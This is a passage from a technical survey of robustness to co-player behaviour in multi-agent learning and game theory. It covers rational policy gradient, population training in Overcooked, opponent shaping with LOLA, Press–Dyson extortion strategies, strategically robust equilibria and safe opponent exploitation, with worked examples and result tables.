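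Their remedy is to allow only partners who are rational in a weak sense. The partner's policy $\sigma$ must be a best response to at least one policy $\pi'$ that the agent might have used:

$$\min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma) \quad \text{subject to } \sigma \in \mathrm{br}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

Dropping the sofa is never a best response for the partner, because it earns −1, while choosing a door at random earns 0.5 on average whatever the agent does. Going through either door is a best response to an agent that usually chooses that door. If the agent goes left with probability $x$, its expected reward with the worst rational partner is $\min(x, 1-x)$. The agent's best policy against such a partner is to choose each door half the time, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5.

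Worst-case training gives a sensible guarantee against a partner whose habits are fixed but unknown, but it is too cautious for a partner who adapts to the agent. If the agent always goes left and the partner notices, both get a payoff of 1 every time. The condition requires the partner to best-respond to some policy, but not necessarily the one the agent deploys.

### Rational policy gradient

Checking directly whether a neural network's policy is a best response to something would be very hard. Rational policy gradient (RPG) avoids this check by controlling how the adversary learns. The agent and its adversary are the base agents, whose policies the designer wants. The adversary also trains with a manipulator, an extra partner that the designer discards after training. The adversary is trained only to maximize its own reward. The manipulator is trained to reduce the agent's reward, but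 can do so only by changing what the adversary learns.

Let $\theta$ and $\theta^M$ be the parameters of the adversary and the manipulator, and $U$ the adversary's own reward when it plays with the manipulator. One round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and takes a trial step towards more reward, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta U(\theta, \theta^M)$.
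2. The updated adversary plays with the agent, which gives the agent a return of $J(\pi, \theta')$.
3. The algorithm differentiates this return through the trial step to find how a different manipulator would have changed it, and adjusts the manipulator to lower it: $\theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M - \beta \nabla_{\theta^M} J(\pi, \theta')$.
4. The adversary goes back to $\theta$ and takes a real step with the new manipulator, while the agent trains to do better with the adversary.

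In the sofa game, suppose the manipulator goes left with probability $m$, the adversary with probability $c$, and the agent with probability $x$. The adversary earns reward by matching the manipulator, so its trial step changes $c$ by $\alpha(2m - 1)$. The agent's return is $xc + (1-x)(1-c)$, so raising $m$ changes that return at a rate of $2\alpha(2x-1)$. If the agent goes left 80% of the time, the rate is $1.2\alpha$, and the manipulator lowers $m$ to hurt the agent. The adversary then learns to go right, which gives the agent a reason to go right more often. The adversary never learns to drop the sofa, because it would lose 1 by doing so with any manipulator.

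These updates can cycle around the equal mix, but in the experiments they settled on it when the manipulator looked several trial steps ahead. A manipulator could also do harm by keeping the adversary from practising situations that arise only with the real agent. Lauffer and colleagues prevent this by having the adversary do a small part of its training with the real agent.

One test of RPG used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. An existing method trains two policies, each to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the other, in the hope of finding different strategies. In a small kitchen, copies scored 240 together, but mixed pairs scored 1.25 because the cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser to block each other. With RPG, mixed pairs also scored 240, which suggests that this kitchen allows few incompatible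 strategies. RPG also found a real weakness in a cook trained by self-play, which relied on its partner moving around it clockwise. Its score fell from 240 to 4.6 with a partner that moved the other way.

In another game, two agents that can't see each other's position collect red and green coins and score up to 1 for matching colours. The table shows how fixed policies did in training and against two kinds of newly trained attacker, both restricted by RPG. One minimises the policy's reward, and the other looks for behaviour that the policy can't handle well but a different agent could.

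| Training method | Score in training | Reward-minimising attacker | Attacker seeking avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diverse pair with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Training on avoidable losses with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play policy looks robust in the third column only because the attacker used there often failed to find its weakness. The last two methods were robust against both attackers. Adding manipulators made training the diverse pair about three times slower. Nobody has proved that the adversaries RPG produces are always rational.

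### Are real partners rational in this sense?

Beginners often don't play rationally. A new cook who wanders around the kitchen is not playing a best response to anyone. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, measured the effect of training with such partners. An agent trained with partners of mixed skill made 8.6 deliveries on average with an untrained partner, while an agent trained only with fully trained partners made 1.0. When the partner was a model of human play, the two agents made 10.6 and 4.7. Training against an adversary that must be rational would leave out many of the partners that produced these gains.

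The condition is also too loose in games with several steps. Suppose the movers carry a sofa every day. The partner goes left as long as the agent does, but if the agent ever goes right, the partner drops every sofa from then on. This is a best response to an agent that always goes left, because the partner never has to carry out the threat. So a partner can meet the condition and still sabotage any agent that tries the other door. In practice, RPG's policies keep some randomness during training, so such threats probably reduce the adversary's own reward too.

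Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, suggest a stricter condition, under which a rational partner would use the simplest of its best responses. If the partner is sure that the agent always goes left, it goes left too, without making a threat.

### Practising with a population

Most work on cooperation with strangers trains an agent with many ordinary partners rather than adversaries. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play prepares agents less well for teamwork than for competition. An agent that expects perfect play does even better when an opponent makes a mistake, but it may choose a plan that fails badly when a partner makes one.

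Researchers recorded people playing Overcooked together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained an agent with that model as its partner. In a study with 60 people, the agent did better than self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The self-play agents did not adjust to their human partners. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited while the human filled the other.

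Strouse and colleagues used no human data. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to do well with them on average. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner.

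Training with a population in this way maximises the average objective, with partners in place of physical situations. The agents have memory, so they can see which pot a partner prefers and adapt to it, much as a robot can work out how slippery the floor is. But the population was fixed before the agent's training began, and the partners' policies don't depend on the policy the designer deploys. The result is therefore distributional robustness over partners, however well the agent adapts during an episode.

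Human partners do change their behavior. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to keep out of the way of a self-play agent that always took the same route. The researchers suspect this is why their own agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Their agent couldn't learn to use such adaptation because the model it trained with never adapted.

### Partners who can be steered

An agent trained only with partners that never change their behavior learns to follow, and so misses the opportunity when a partner could switch to something better. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds partners with limited flexibility to the training population. It first trains partners that each follow one convention, such as always meeting at a particular landmark, and then trains more flexible partners, each as a best response to a few of these conventions. The final agent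 trains with both kinds, so it has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and steer the partner to the best of them.

Suppose two players have 20 rounds and two conventions, worth 1 and 0.5 per round, and the partner starts with the worse one. An agent that follows the partner throughout earns 10. An agent that holds out for the better convention earns nothing for the first four rounds. If the partner then switches, the agent earns 16 in total. If the partner never switches, the agent gives in after those four rounds and earns 8. Holding out has the higher expected payoff if more than a quarter of partners would switch.

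The next table compares ConventionPlay with the method of Strouse and colleagues in three tasks where some conventions yield higher rewards than others. Scores are normalised returns.

| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: Strouse and colleagues' method | Flexible partners: ConventionPlay | Flexible partners: Strouse and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 24.0 |
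| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Dividing factory work | 44.7 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

In the matching task, the ConventionPlay agent held out for three to six rounds against a fixed partner, while most rivals gave in within three. When all conventions gave the same reward, holding out had no benefit, and ConventionPlay sometimes did worse than its rivals.

The flexible partners react during an episode, but their rules for reacting were fixed in training, so none of them can learn over many episodes that the agent gives in after six rounds. A partner gains little from knowing this when both players have the same rewards. But if each player preferred a different convention, a partner who knew when the agent gives in could wait for it to do so.

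### The worst partner in the population

Training on the average can leave an agent helpless with a few unusual partners. A designer can instead maximise the return with the worst partner in a fixed population, or minimise the largest regret. Regret here is the difference between what the best response to a partner would earn and what the agent earns with that partner:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\sigma} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \sigma) - J(\pi, \sigma) \Big].$$

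In the sofa game, regret is zero with a partner who always drops the sofa, because nobody could do better. It is $1 - x$ with a partner who goes left and $x$ with one who goes right. Minimax regret therefore also leads to the equal mix, without any condition on the partner's rationality. However, the designer needs a good estimate of the best response to every partner.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) compare all three objectives in a three-round prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 4 per round instead of 3. They trained agents with nine simple partners, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, and tested them with 512 slightly altered versions of these partners.

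| Training objective | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average return | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Best worst-case return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

Training for the worst-case return concentrated on the partner who always defects, so the agent learned to defect and had no practice with partners who cooperated. Its regret was 9, the same as when two players always defect, since each gets 3 and could have had 12.

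Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the agent can do with new partners, if each is close to one it has already met. The altered partners' action probabilities differed from the originals' by up to 0.25. For that distance, the bound allows a fall of 11.25 points in a game where the most anyone can earn is 15. The worst return in the test was still 3.00, so the agent was far more robust than the bound guarantees.

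In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, training for the worst-case return did best, averaging 196, compared with 172 for regret training and 151 for average-return training. The differences can't all be due to the objectives, because average-return training scored lower even on the average over its own training partners. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting practice towards difficult partners works like a good curriculum, and that poor estimates of the best responses held regret training back. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) similarly reports that two training methods cooperated better with a model of human play in all five kitchens tested when they used return instead of regret.

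These populations contained partners trained to cook, so the worst case was never hopeless. Regret matters more when an algorithm invents the partners, because regret is then needed to rule out saboteurs. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows that regret alone doesn't fully rule them out. For example, a partner might cooperate only if the agent opens with one particular sequence of ten left and right turns, and otherwise drop every sofa. Someone who knows the sequence does very well with this partner, so an agent that doesn't know it has high regret. But there are 1,024 possible sequences, and practising with one such partner doesn't help with another that requires a different sequence.

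ROTATE therefore rewards the generated partner both for the agent's regret and for how well the partner does with its own best response. If returns range from −1 to 1 and the second reward has three times the weight of the first, the partner must be able to earn at least 0.5 with someone. The partner with the secret sequence still passes this test, so ROTATE applies the objective at every state visited in training, including those after a wrong opening, where nobody can do well with a partner who drops every sofa. In Overcooked and a food-gathering game, agents trained with ROTATE did substantially better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with earlier methods.

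### Partners who keep learning

A partner who learns from the agent can end up behaving unlike any member of such a population. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's impossibility result relied on a partner who never forgives, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove that forgiveness isn't enough to rule out such a result. In their game, two players choose among $N$ doors and get a payoff of 1 if they choose the same one. The partner is forgiving in the sense that if the agent commits to one door forever, its long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what it did before.

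An agent that eventually settles on one door can miss a better one if its partner chooses at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, then reliably matches only some other door. An agent that never settles can leave each door too soon, because a partner who knows its algorithm can predict how long it will stay and wait a little longer before matching it. With ten doors, for any agent there is some forgiving partner against which it loses at least about 0.32 per round, out of a possible 1. If the agent decides at random whether to settle, this partner's strategy may be impossible to compute, so it remains open whether a partner that a computer could run can always cause such a loss.

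Such partners are contrived, but ordinary learners cause a milder version of the problem. If a partner best-responds to the agent's average past behaviour and the agent has chosen left for 1,000 rounds, the agent must choose right for more than 1,000 rounds before the partner switches. An agent that tried the right door only briefly could wrongly conclude that the partner never goes there.

### Shaping what a partner learns

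The agent's policy also determines which behavior earns a learning partner the most reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner will learn to defect against an agent that always cooperates, but a patient one will learn to cooperate against tit-for-tat. Similarly, the learned free-rider in the 2026 resource-sharing study held back when cooperators punished it. Opponent shaping means choosing a policy partly for its effect on what the partner learns.

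The best-known method is LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current policy as fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step of size $\eta$, and takes into account how its own policy affects that step. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $r$ after the partner has cooperated and never after it has defected, while the partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their average payoffs are

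$$V_1 = 1 + 4q - rq(1+q), \qquad V_2 = 1 + 4rq - q(1+rq).$$

LOLA changes $r$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial r} + \eta \, \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial q} \, \frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial r \, \partial q}.$$

If $r$ and $q$ are both 0.5, the first term is −0.75, so an ordinary learner would reciprocate less. The second term is $9\eta$, which is positive because more reciprocity makes the partner learn to cooperate faster, and this benefits the agent. It outweighs the first term if $\eta$ is above 1/12. At $\eta = 1/12$, the partner raises $q$ from 0.5 to about 0.54 in one step. Once $r$ is above 0.5, the partner gains from cooperating more at every value of $q$. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA learners usually ended up playing something like tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners mostly defected.

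One reply is that LOLA assumes the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can leave both worse off, and proposed a more stable version. In the game of chicken, for example, if both drivers stay on course with probability $x$, an ordinary learner's incentive to raise $x$ is $1 - 3x$, which is negative when $x$ is above 1/3. LOLA adds $3\eta(4+3x)$, because each driver expects to teach the other to swerve. With $\eta = 0.1$, the total is $2.2 - 2.1x$, which is positive for every possible $x$, so both drivers learn to stay on course every time and crash.

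A LOLA learner also needs to know how its partner learns. Sriraman and colleagues note that a later method, M-FOS, doesn't need this knowledge but has to reset the partner's learning many times. This is possible in simulation but not with a person. RPG avoids both problems because it differentiates through the learning of an adversary that the designer built.

### Extortion and generosity

Shaping can also be used to take advantage of a partner. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. One of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after only the partner cooperated, and 0 after both defected. Whatever the partner does, the long-run average payoffs $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the extortioner and its partner then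 satisfy

$$s_1 - 1 = 3\,(s_2 - 1).$$

The extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its partner's. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the difference between the extortioner's probability of cooperating next and its last move is −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 or 0 in the four cases. Each difference is 1/26 of $(\text{own payoff} - 1) - 3(\text{partner's payoff} - 1)$. The differences must average zero in the long run, because a probability can't keep rising or falling, so this expression must average zero too, which gives the three-to-one ratio.

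A partner who learns selfishly can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's payoff even more. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which gives it 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. An agent that always adapts to others can be extorted in the same way.

A generous strategy of the same family takes the larger share of any loss instead. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation. Otherwise, it cooperates with probability 0.3 if only it cooperated in the last round, 0.8 if only its partner did, and 0.2 if both defected. Its payoff therefore falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as its partner's does. The table shows the agent's long-run average payoff for five policies, assuming tit-for-tat starts by cooperating.

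| Agent's policy | Partner always defects | Partner learns a best response | Partner is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Extortionate | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Generous | 0.78 | 3 | 3 |

Extortion is the best of these policies against a selfish learner, but two extortioners each get a payoff of only 1. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze argued in 2013 that extortion therefore can't last in an evolving population, where successful strategies soon play against copies of themselves. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in the same year that generous strategies do well in large populations.

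The other reply is that a partner who recognises extortion can refuse to go along with it. By the equation above, the extortioner loses three points for every point the partner gives up. Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested this in 2014 by having people play against computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people didn't cooperate fully with extortioners, even though holding back cost them money.

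## Protection against a limited range of co-player behaviour

A prediction of what co-players will do can be wrong, but preparing for everything they might do is often needlessly cautious. Several methods protect an agent against co-players who stay fairly close to a prediction. The prediction may be an equilibrium of the game, a model built from an opponent's past play, or a belief that the agent revises during a match.

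### An uncertainty set around the equilibrium

Lanzetti and colleagues use the equilibrium itself as the prediction. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply to the worst behaviour within a distance $\varepsilon$ of what the others do at that equilibrium:

$$\bar\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} \min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\pi_{-i})} J_i(\pi_i, \sigma) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

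Here $\bar\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' equilibrium policies, and $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\pi_{-i})$ contains every joint behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of them, including coordinated deviations by several co-players. A radius of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a large enough radius gives the security policies. The designer fixes the set in advance in distributionally robust optimisation, whereas here the centre of each agent's set depends on the others' policies, and those policies depend on the others' own sets.

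The distance comes from optimal transport. The designer specifies how far apart any two actions are. The distance between two policies is then the smallest possible total of probability moved times the distance it moves when turning one policy into the other. If all different actions are 1 apart, this is total variation. A designer could instead place gentle braking closer to hard braking than to accelerating, so that the set allows more probability to shift between similar actions.

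Recall the self-driving car approaching a father and daughter at the kerb. Lanzetti and colleagues give these payoffs, with the car's first:

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Car slows down | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

Suppose the family waits at equilibrium and the car guards against a total variation of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the family crosses with probability $\varepsilon$. The car then gets $10 - 60\varepsilon$ by maintaining speed, $9 - 14\varepsilon$ by slowing down and 0 by stopping, so slowing down is best when $\varepsilon$ is between 1/46 (about 0.02) and 9/14 (about 0.64). The family's best reply to a car that slows down is to wait, so for these values of $\varepsilon$, waiting and slowing down form a robust equilibrium.

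The game also has a Nash equilibrium where the car stops and the family crosses. This equilibrium holds only up to a radius of 0.1, because the family would rather wait if the car might maintain speed with a probability above 0.1. In Lanzetti and colleagues' numerical solutions, the three thresholds are slightly higher, at 0.03, 0.11 and 0.66. Between 0.11 and 0.66, the only robust equilibrium is the one where the car slows down and the family waits.

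Slowing down lowers the car's payoff by only 1 if the family waits, and it avoids the gridlock that the security policies produce. The family still gets −1, and it loses the equilibrium where it crosses safely and gets 10.

The example also shows why the distance must allow for actions that the equilibrium never uses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is infinite if one gives some probability to an event that the other rules out. If the family always waits at equilibrium, a set based on this divergence excludes any behaviour in which the family crosses, however large the radius, so the car would maintain its speed.

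With optimal transport, a strategically robust equilibrium exists at every radius under the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium, such as a finite number of actions. Finding one is also no harder in the worst case than finding a Nash equilibrium, because both problems belong to a complexity class called PPAD. The proof replaces the radius with a price. An imagined adversary can swap the family's waiting for crossing, but pays the car $\lambda$ for doing so, and the car pays $\lambda\varepsilon$ for this protection. If the car slows down, it gets

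$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[\min(9,\, -5 + \lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\big] = 9 - 14\varepsilon,$$

with $\lambda = 14$ when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. This is the same worst case as before, but the agent now only has to maximise over its policy and a price. Large games can still be intractable, as they are for Nash equilibria.

### When hedging raises everyone's payoff

Lanzetti and colleagues found several games where robustness raised every player's payoff. In one, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The worker's payoff comes first:

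| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, and their average payoffs are 5 and −2.5. With a radius $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.5, both probabilities fall to $1/2 - \varepsilon$. The worker guards against more inspections than actually happen, so fewer are needed to discourage shirking. The employer similarly guards against more shirking than actually happens. At a radius of 0.25, the worker's average payoff rises to 5.625 and the employer's to 0.625.

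In another game, two players each decide whether to pay 0.4 towards a public good that gives both of them 1 if at least one contributes. At the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each averages 0.6. A radius of 0.2 makes them contribute more often and raises the average to 0.64, but at a radius of 0.4 it falls back to 0.6. The game also has Nash equilibria where only one player contributes. These give the players 1.6 in total, compared with 1.28 at the best radius, but one player pays the whole cost.

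Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated four firms competing in three markets. Each firm produced less to protect itself against overproduction by the others, and every firm's profit rose. An example with two firms, free production and a price of 12 minus total output shows why. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each guards against 3 extra units from its rival, both produce 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. A cartel would choose the same output, so the firms gain at their customers' expense.

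Robustness doesn't always help. In a two-driver routing game, it shortened both journeys when a shortcut made the worst Nash equilibrium slower, but it changed nothing when there was no shortcut. It can't produce cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection is always the best response. In two-player zero-sum games, the radius makes no difference because the equilibrium policies are already security policies. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the radius mattered because the set was centred on a biased training population.

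### Hedging over time

Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend the idea to agents who jointly control a system over many steps. They replace the radius with a penalty. Each agent plans against an imagined adversary who controls the other agents' inputs and incurs a larger penalty the further those inputs depart from the other agents' policies. A very high penalty gives the Nash equilibrium.

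In their example, two players try to keep a number close to zero. The number grows by 5% per step if neither acts, and each player's loss increases with the square of its own effort and the square of the final value. At the Nash equilibrium, each player supplies half of the correction and the number shrinks by only about 2% per step, so it would grow if one player stopped. When player 1 hedges strongly and player 2 doesn't, the number shrinks by 54% per step, and the system stays stable even if player 2's policy changes somewhat.

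Solving the equations for a long horizon shows that this protection raises player 1's cost about thirteenfold and leaves player 1 doing almost all the work, while player 2's cost falls almost to zero. Robustness can therefore lead to free-riding as well as cooperation. The follow-up paper, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026), reports other examples where hedging improved individual performance or total welfare. It also proves that with enough robustness, repeated best responses starting near the right policies converge to an equilibrium, even over an infinite horizon.

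### Trusting a model of one opponent

An agent with records of an opponent's play can centre its protection on those instead. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine playing a new version of a poker program after studying the old one. They might expect it to play 75% of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. A restricted Nash response is the best policy if the opponent follows the model $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most:

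$$\max_{\pi} \Big[\, p\, J(\pi, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p) \min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma) \Big].$$

With $p = 1$, this is a best response to the model, and with $p = 0$ it is an equilibrium policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the model is the earlier training population of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, uniform play is best for $p$ below 2/3 and always playing paper is best above 8/9. At $p = 0.75$, the best policy plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest. Against the model, it earns two-thirds as much as always playing paper, but its worst loss is a third as large. Johanson and colleagues prove that this trade-off is always efficient, meaning that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

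They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. They chose $p$ for each opponent to keep exploitability near 100. Each average in the table covers the same eight opponents, including the one modelled.

| Opponent modelled | Best response: against it | Best response: average | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average |
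|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

A near-equilibrium player averaged 56 against the same eight programs. The restricted responses avoided the heavy losses that the best responses suffered against other opponents, but only two of the four averaged more than the near-equilibrium player. The researchers then let a program switch among restricted responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and another opponent, S2298, during 1,000-hand matches. This program won more than the near-equilibrium player against two independently developed programs, while one that switched among best responses did badly.

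None of these opponents had trained against the finished counter-strategies, so the results provide little evidence about strategic robustness. The exploitability limit provides some strategic robustness, but Johanson and colleagues calculated it in a simplified game with about six billion states. The full game has almost $10^{18}$ states, and an opponent there might win more than the limit.

### Risking only what the opponent gives away

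Even a small permitted loss adds up if the opponent can inflict it on every hand. A loss of 0.1 small bets per hand comes to 1,000 small bets over 10,000 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, instead require the agent's total expected winnings to be at least what equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

One way to achieve this in a zero-sum game is to keep an account $k_t$, which starts at zero and records how much the opponent has given away. In each round, the agent can use any policy $\pi_t$ with exploitability of at most $k_t$. After the opponent takes action $b_t$, the account becomes

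$$k_{t+1} = k_t + J(\pi_t, b_t) - v^*.$$

The agent never risks more than the account contains, so the account can never fall below zero. The agent's expected winnings therefore never fall below the value of the game.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player who hesitates loses the throw. If the opponent hesitates while the agent is playing uniformly at random, the agent gains 1 above the value of the game. It can then play paper with certainty on the next throw, because even a loss would only bring its total gain back to zero.

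The account must record expected winnings rather than actual ones. Suppose an agent plays its first throw of rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random, wins by luck a third of the time, and after each win risks those winnings by playing paper on the second throw. An opponent who knows this will play scissors after each such win, so the agent loses 1/3 on average over the two throws.

This approach gives full strategic robustness, but sometimes leaves the agent no safe way to exploit its opponent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, uniform play earns 0 against everything, so the agent never builds up a surplus to risk and can't deviate safely even against someone who always plays rock. The agent also has to know the value of the game and a policy that guarantees it. A later paper with a similar title, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), relaxes this requirement for agents that know only an approximate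 equilibrium. Its algorithms guarantee that the agent does no worse than the worst case of its original policy.

### Updating the set during a race

A racing car has much less time to study its opponent. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *FormulaZero*, first generate a varied library of driving styles through self-play. During a race, the car keeps a belief $w$, which gives each style a probability, and revises it as it watches its opponent. It then chooses the path with the lowest expected cost under the worst belief $q$ that satisfies

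$$\sum_i \frac{(q_i - w_i)^2}{w_i} \le \rho,$$

where the designer sets the radius $\rho$ in advance.

Suppose the opponent's style is either cautious or aggressive. Overtaking has a cost of 0 against a cautious opponent and 10 against an aggressive one, while staying behind has a cost of 3 against either. If $\rho = 0.04$ and the car assigns a 25% probability to the aggressive style, the highest permitted probability is about 34%. The worst-case expected cost of overtaking is then about 3.4, so the car stays behind, even though the expected cost under its own belief is 2.5. If the car's belief in aggression is 20% instead, the worst-case expected cost falls to 2.8 and the car overtakes.

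The protection shrinks as the car becomes more certain. If the car gives a driving style a 1% chance, the set allows that chance to rise to only 3%, and if the car gives it zero, the chance stays at zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same problem, since the set can't include a style that the belief rules out. An opponent could drive cautiously until the car is almost sure of it and then block an overtaking move. Sinha and colleagues don't promise worst-case protection, and say that designers could combine their method with others that do.

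### Co-players with a reason to leave the set

A self-interested co-player may do better outside the set than inside it. In the inspection game with a radius of 0.25, the employer is protected against shirking up to 50% of the time, and it inspects 25% of the time. A worker who discovers the inspection rate can shirk every time and average 7.5 instead of 5.625. The employer then averages −8.75, which is worse than the −5 it could have guaranteed by always inspecting.

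The car that slows down doesn't have this problem. A family that knows the car will slow down still prefers to wait, because crossing would mean a loss of 10 instead of 1. A designer who knows the co-players' payoffs can therefore check whether their best response to the finished policy lies in the set. If it does, the guarantee holds against that response.

If it doesn't, enlarging the set may not be the best remedy. An employer who commits to inspecting 51% of the time makes working slightly better for the worker than shirking, and averages 2.45 if the worker responds by working. Hedging instead lowered inspections from 50% to 25%. Designing for the worker's response does better than the Nash equilibrium, the robust equilibrium at this radius or the security policy, but it depends on the worker knowing the policy and responding rationally.

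Damer and Gini propose a method for choosing policies in general two-player games. The chosen policies do well against the opponent's predicted behaviour, allow for an opponent who best-responds to the policy, and limit the worst-case loss. The user still has to specify how much risk is tolerable.

### Choosing the radius

An existence theorem that holds for every radius gives no basis for choosing one. Sometimes the choice hardly matters, as in the car example, where slowing down is the only robust equilibrium over more than half the range. But in the inspection game, at radii up to 0.5, any change in the radius changes both players' behaviour. Johanson and colleagues set a limit on exploitability and adjusted $p$ to meet it, but they still had to judge what losses were acceptable.

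Another approach is to derive the set from data. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes a method that models the opponent with a set of strategies likely to contain the true one. With high probability, the agent earns more than its security value, and it exploits the opponent once it has enough observations. If an opponent plays rock about half the time, a 95% confidence interval for that frequency is roughly ±0.1 after 100 throws and ±0.01 after 10,000. The narrower interval supports a small radius if the opponent's habits are fixed. But an opponent who has been pretending can switch to scissors on the next throw, and its new strategy would then be far outside either interval.

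*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) separates two dangers, deceptive opponents and errors in the model, and notes that most earlier methods handle only one well. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) lets probability move freely among a group of opponent types whose combined probability is high, and gives regret over rare types a weight of at most $\delta$. It doesn't require the true distribution of types to stay close to the estimate, so the designer has to choose $\delta$ instead of a radius around the estimate.

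Learned exploitation faces the same difficulty. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that reads the record of earlier hands in a match. In a small version of hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from weak opponents, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. It did about as well against weak opponents it had not met in training. They assumed that these weak opponents would not adapt. They also trained the agent against frozen earlier versions of itself, which did react to the history of play, but a new adversary could still learn to feign a weakness and then exploit the agent's response.
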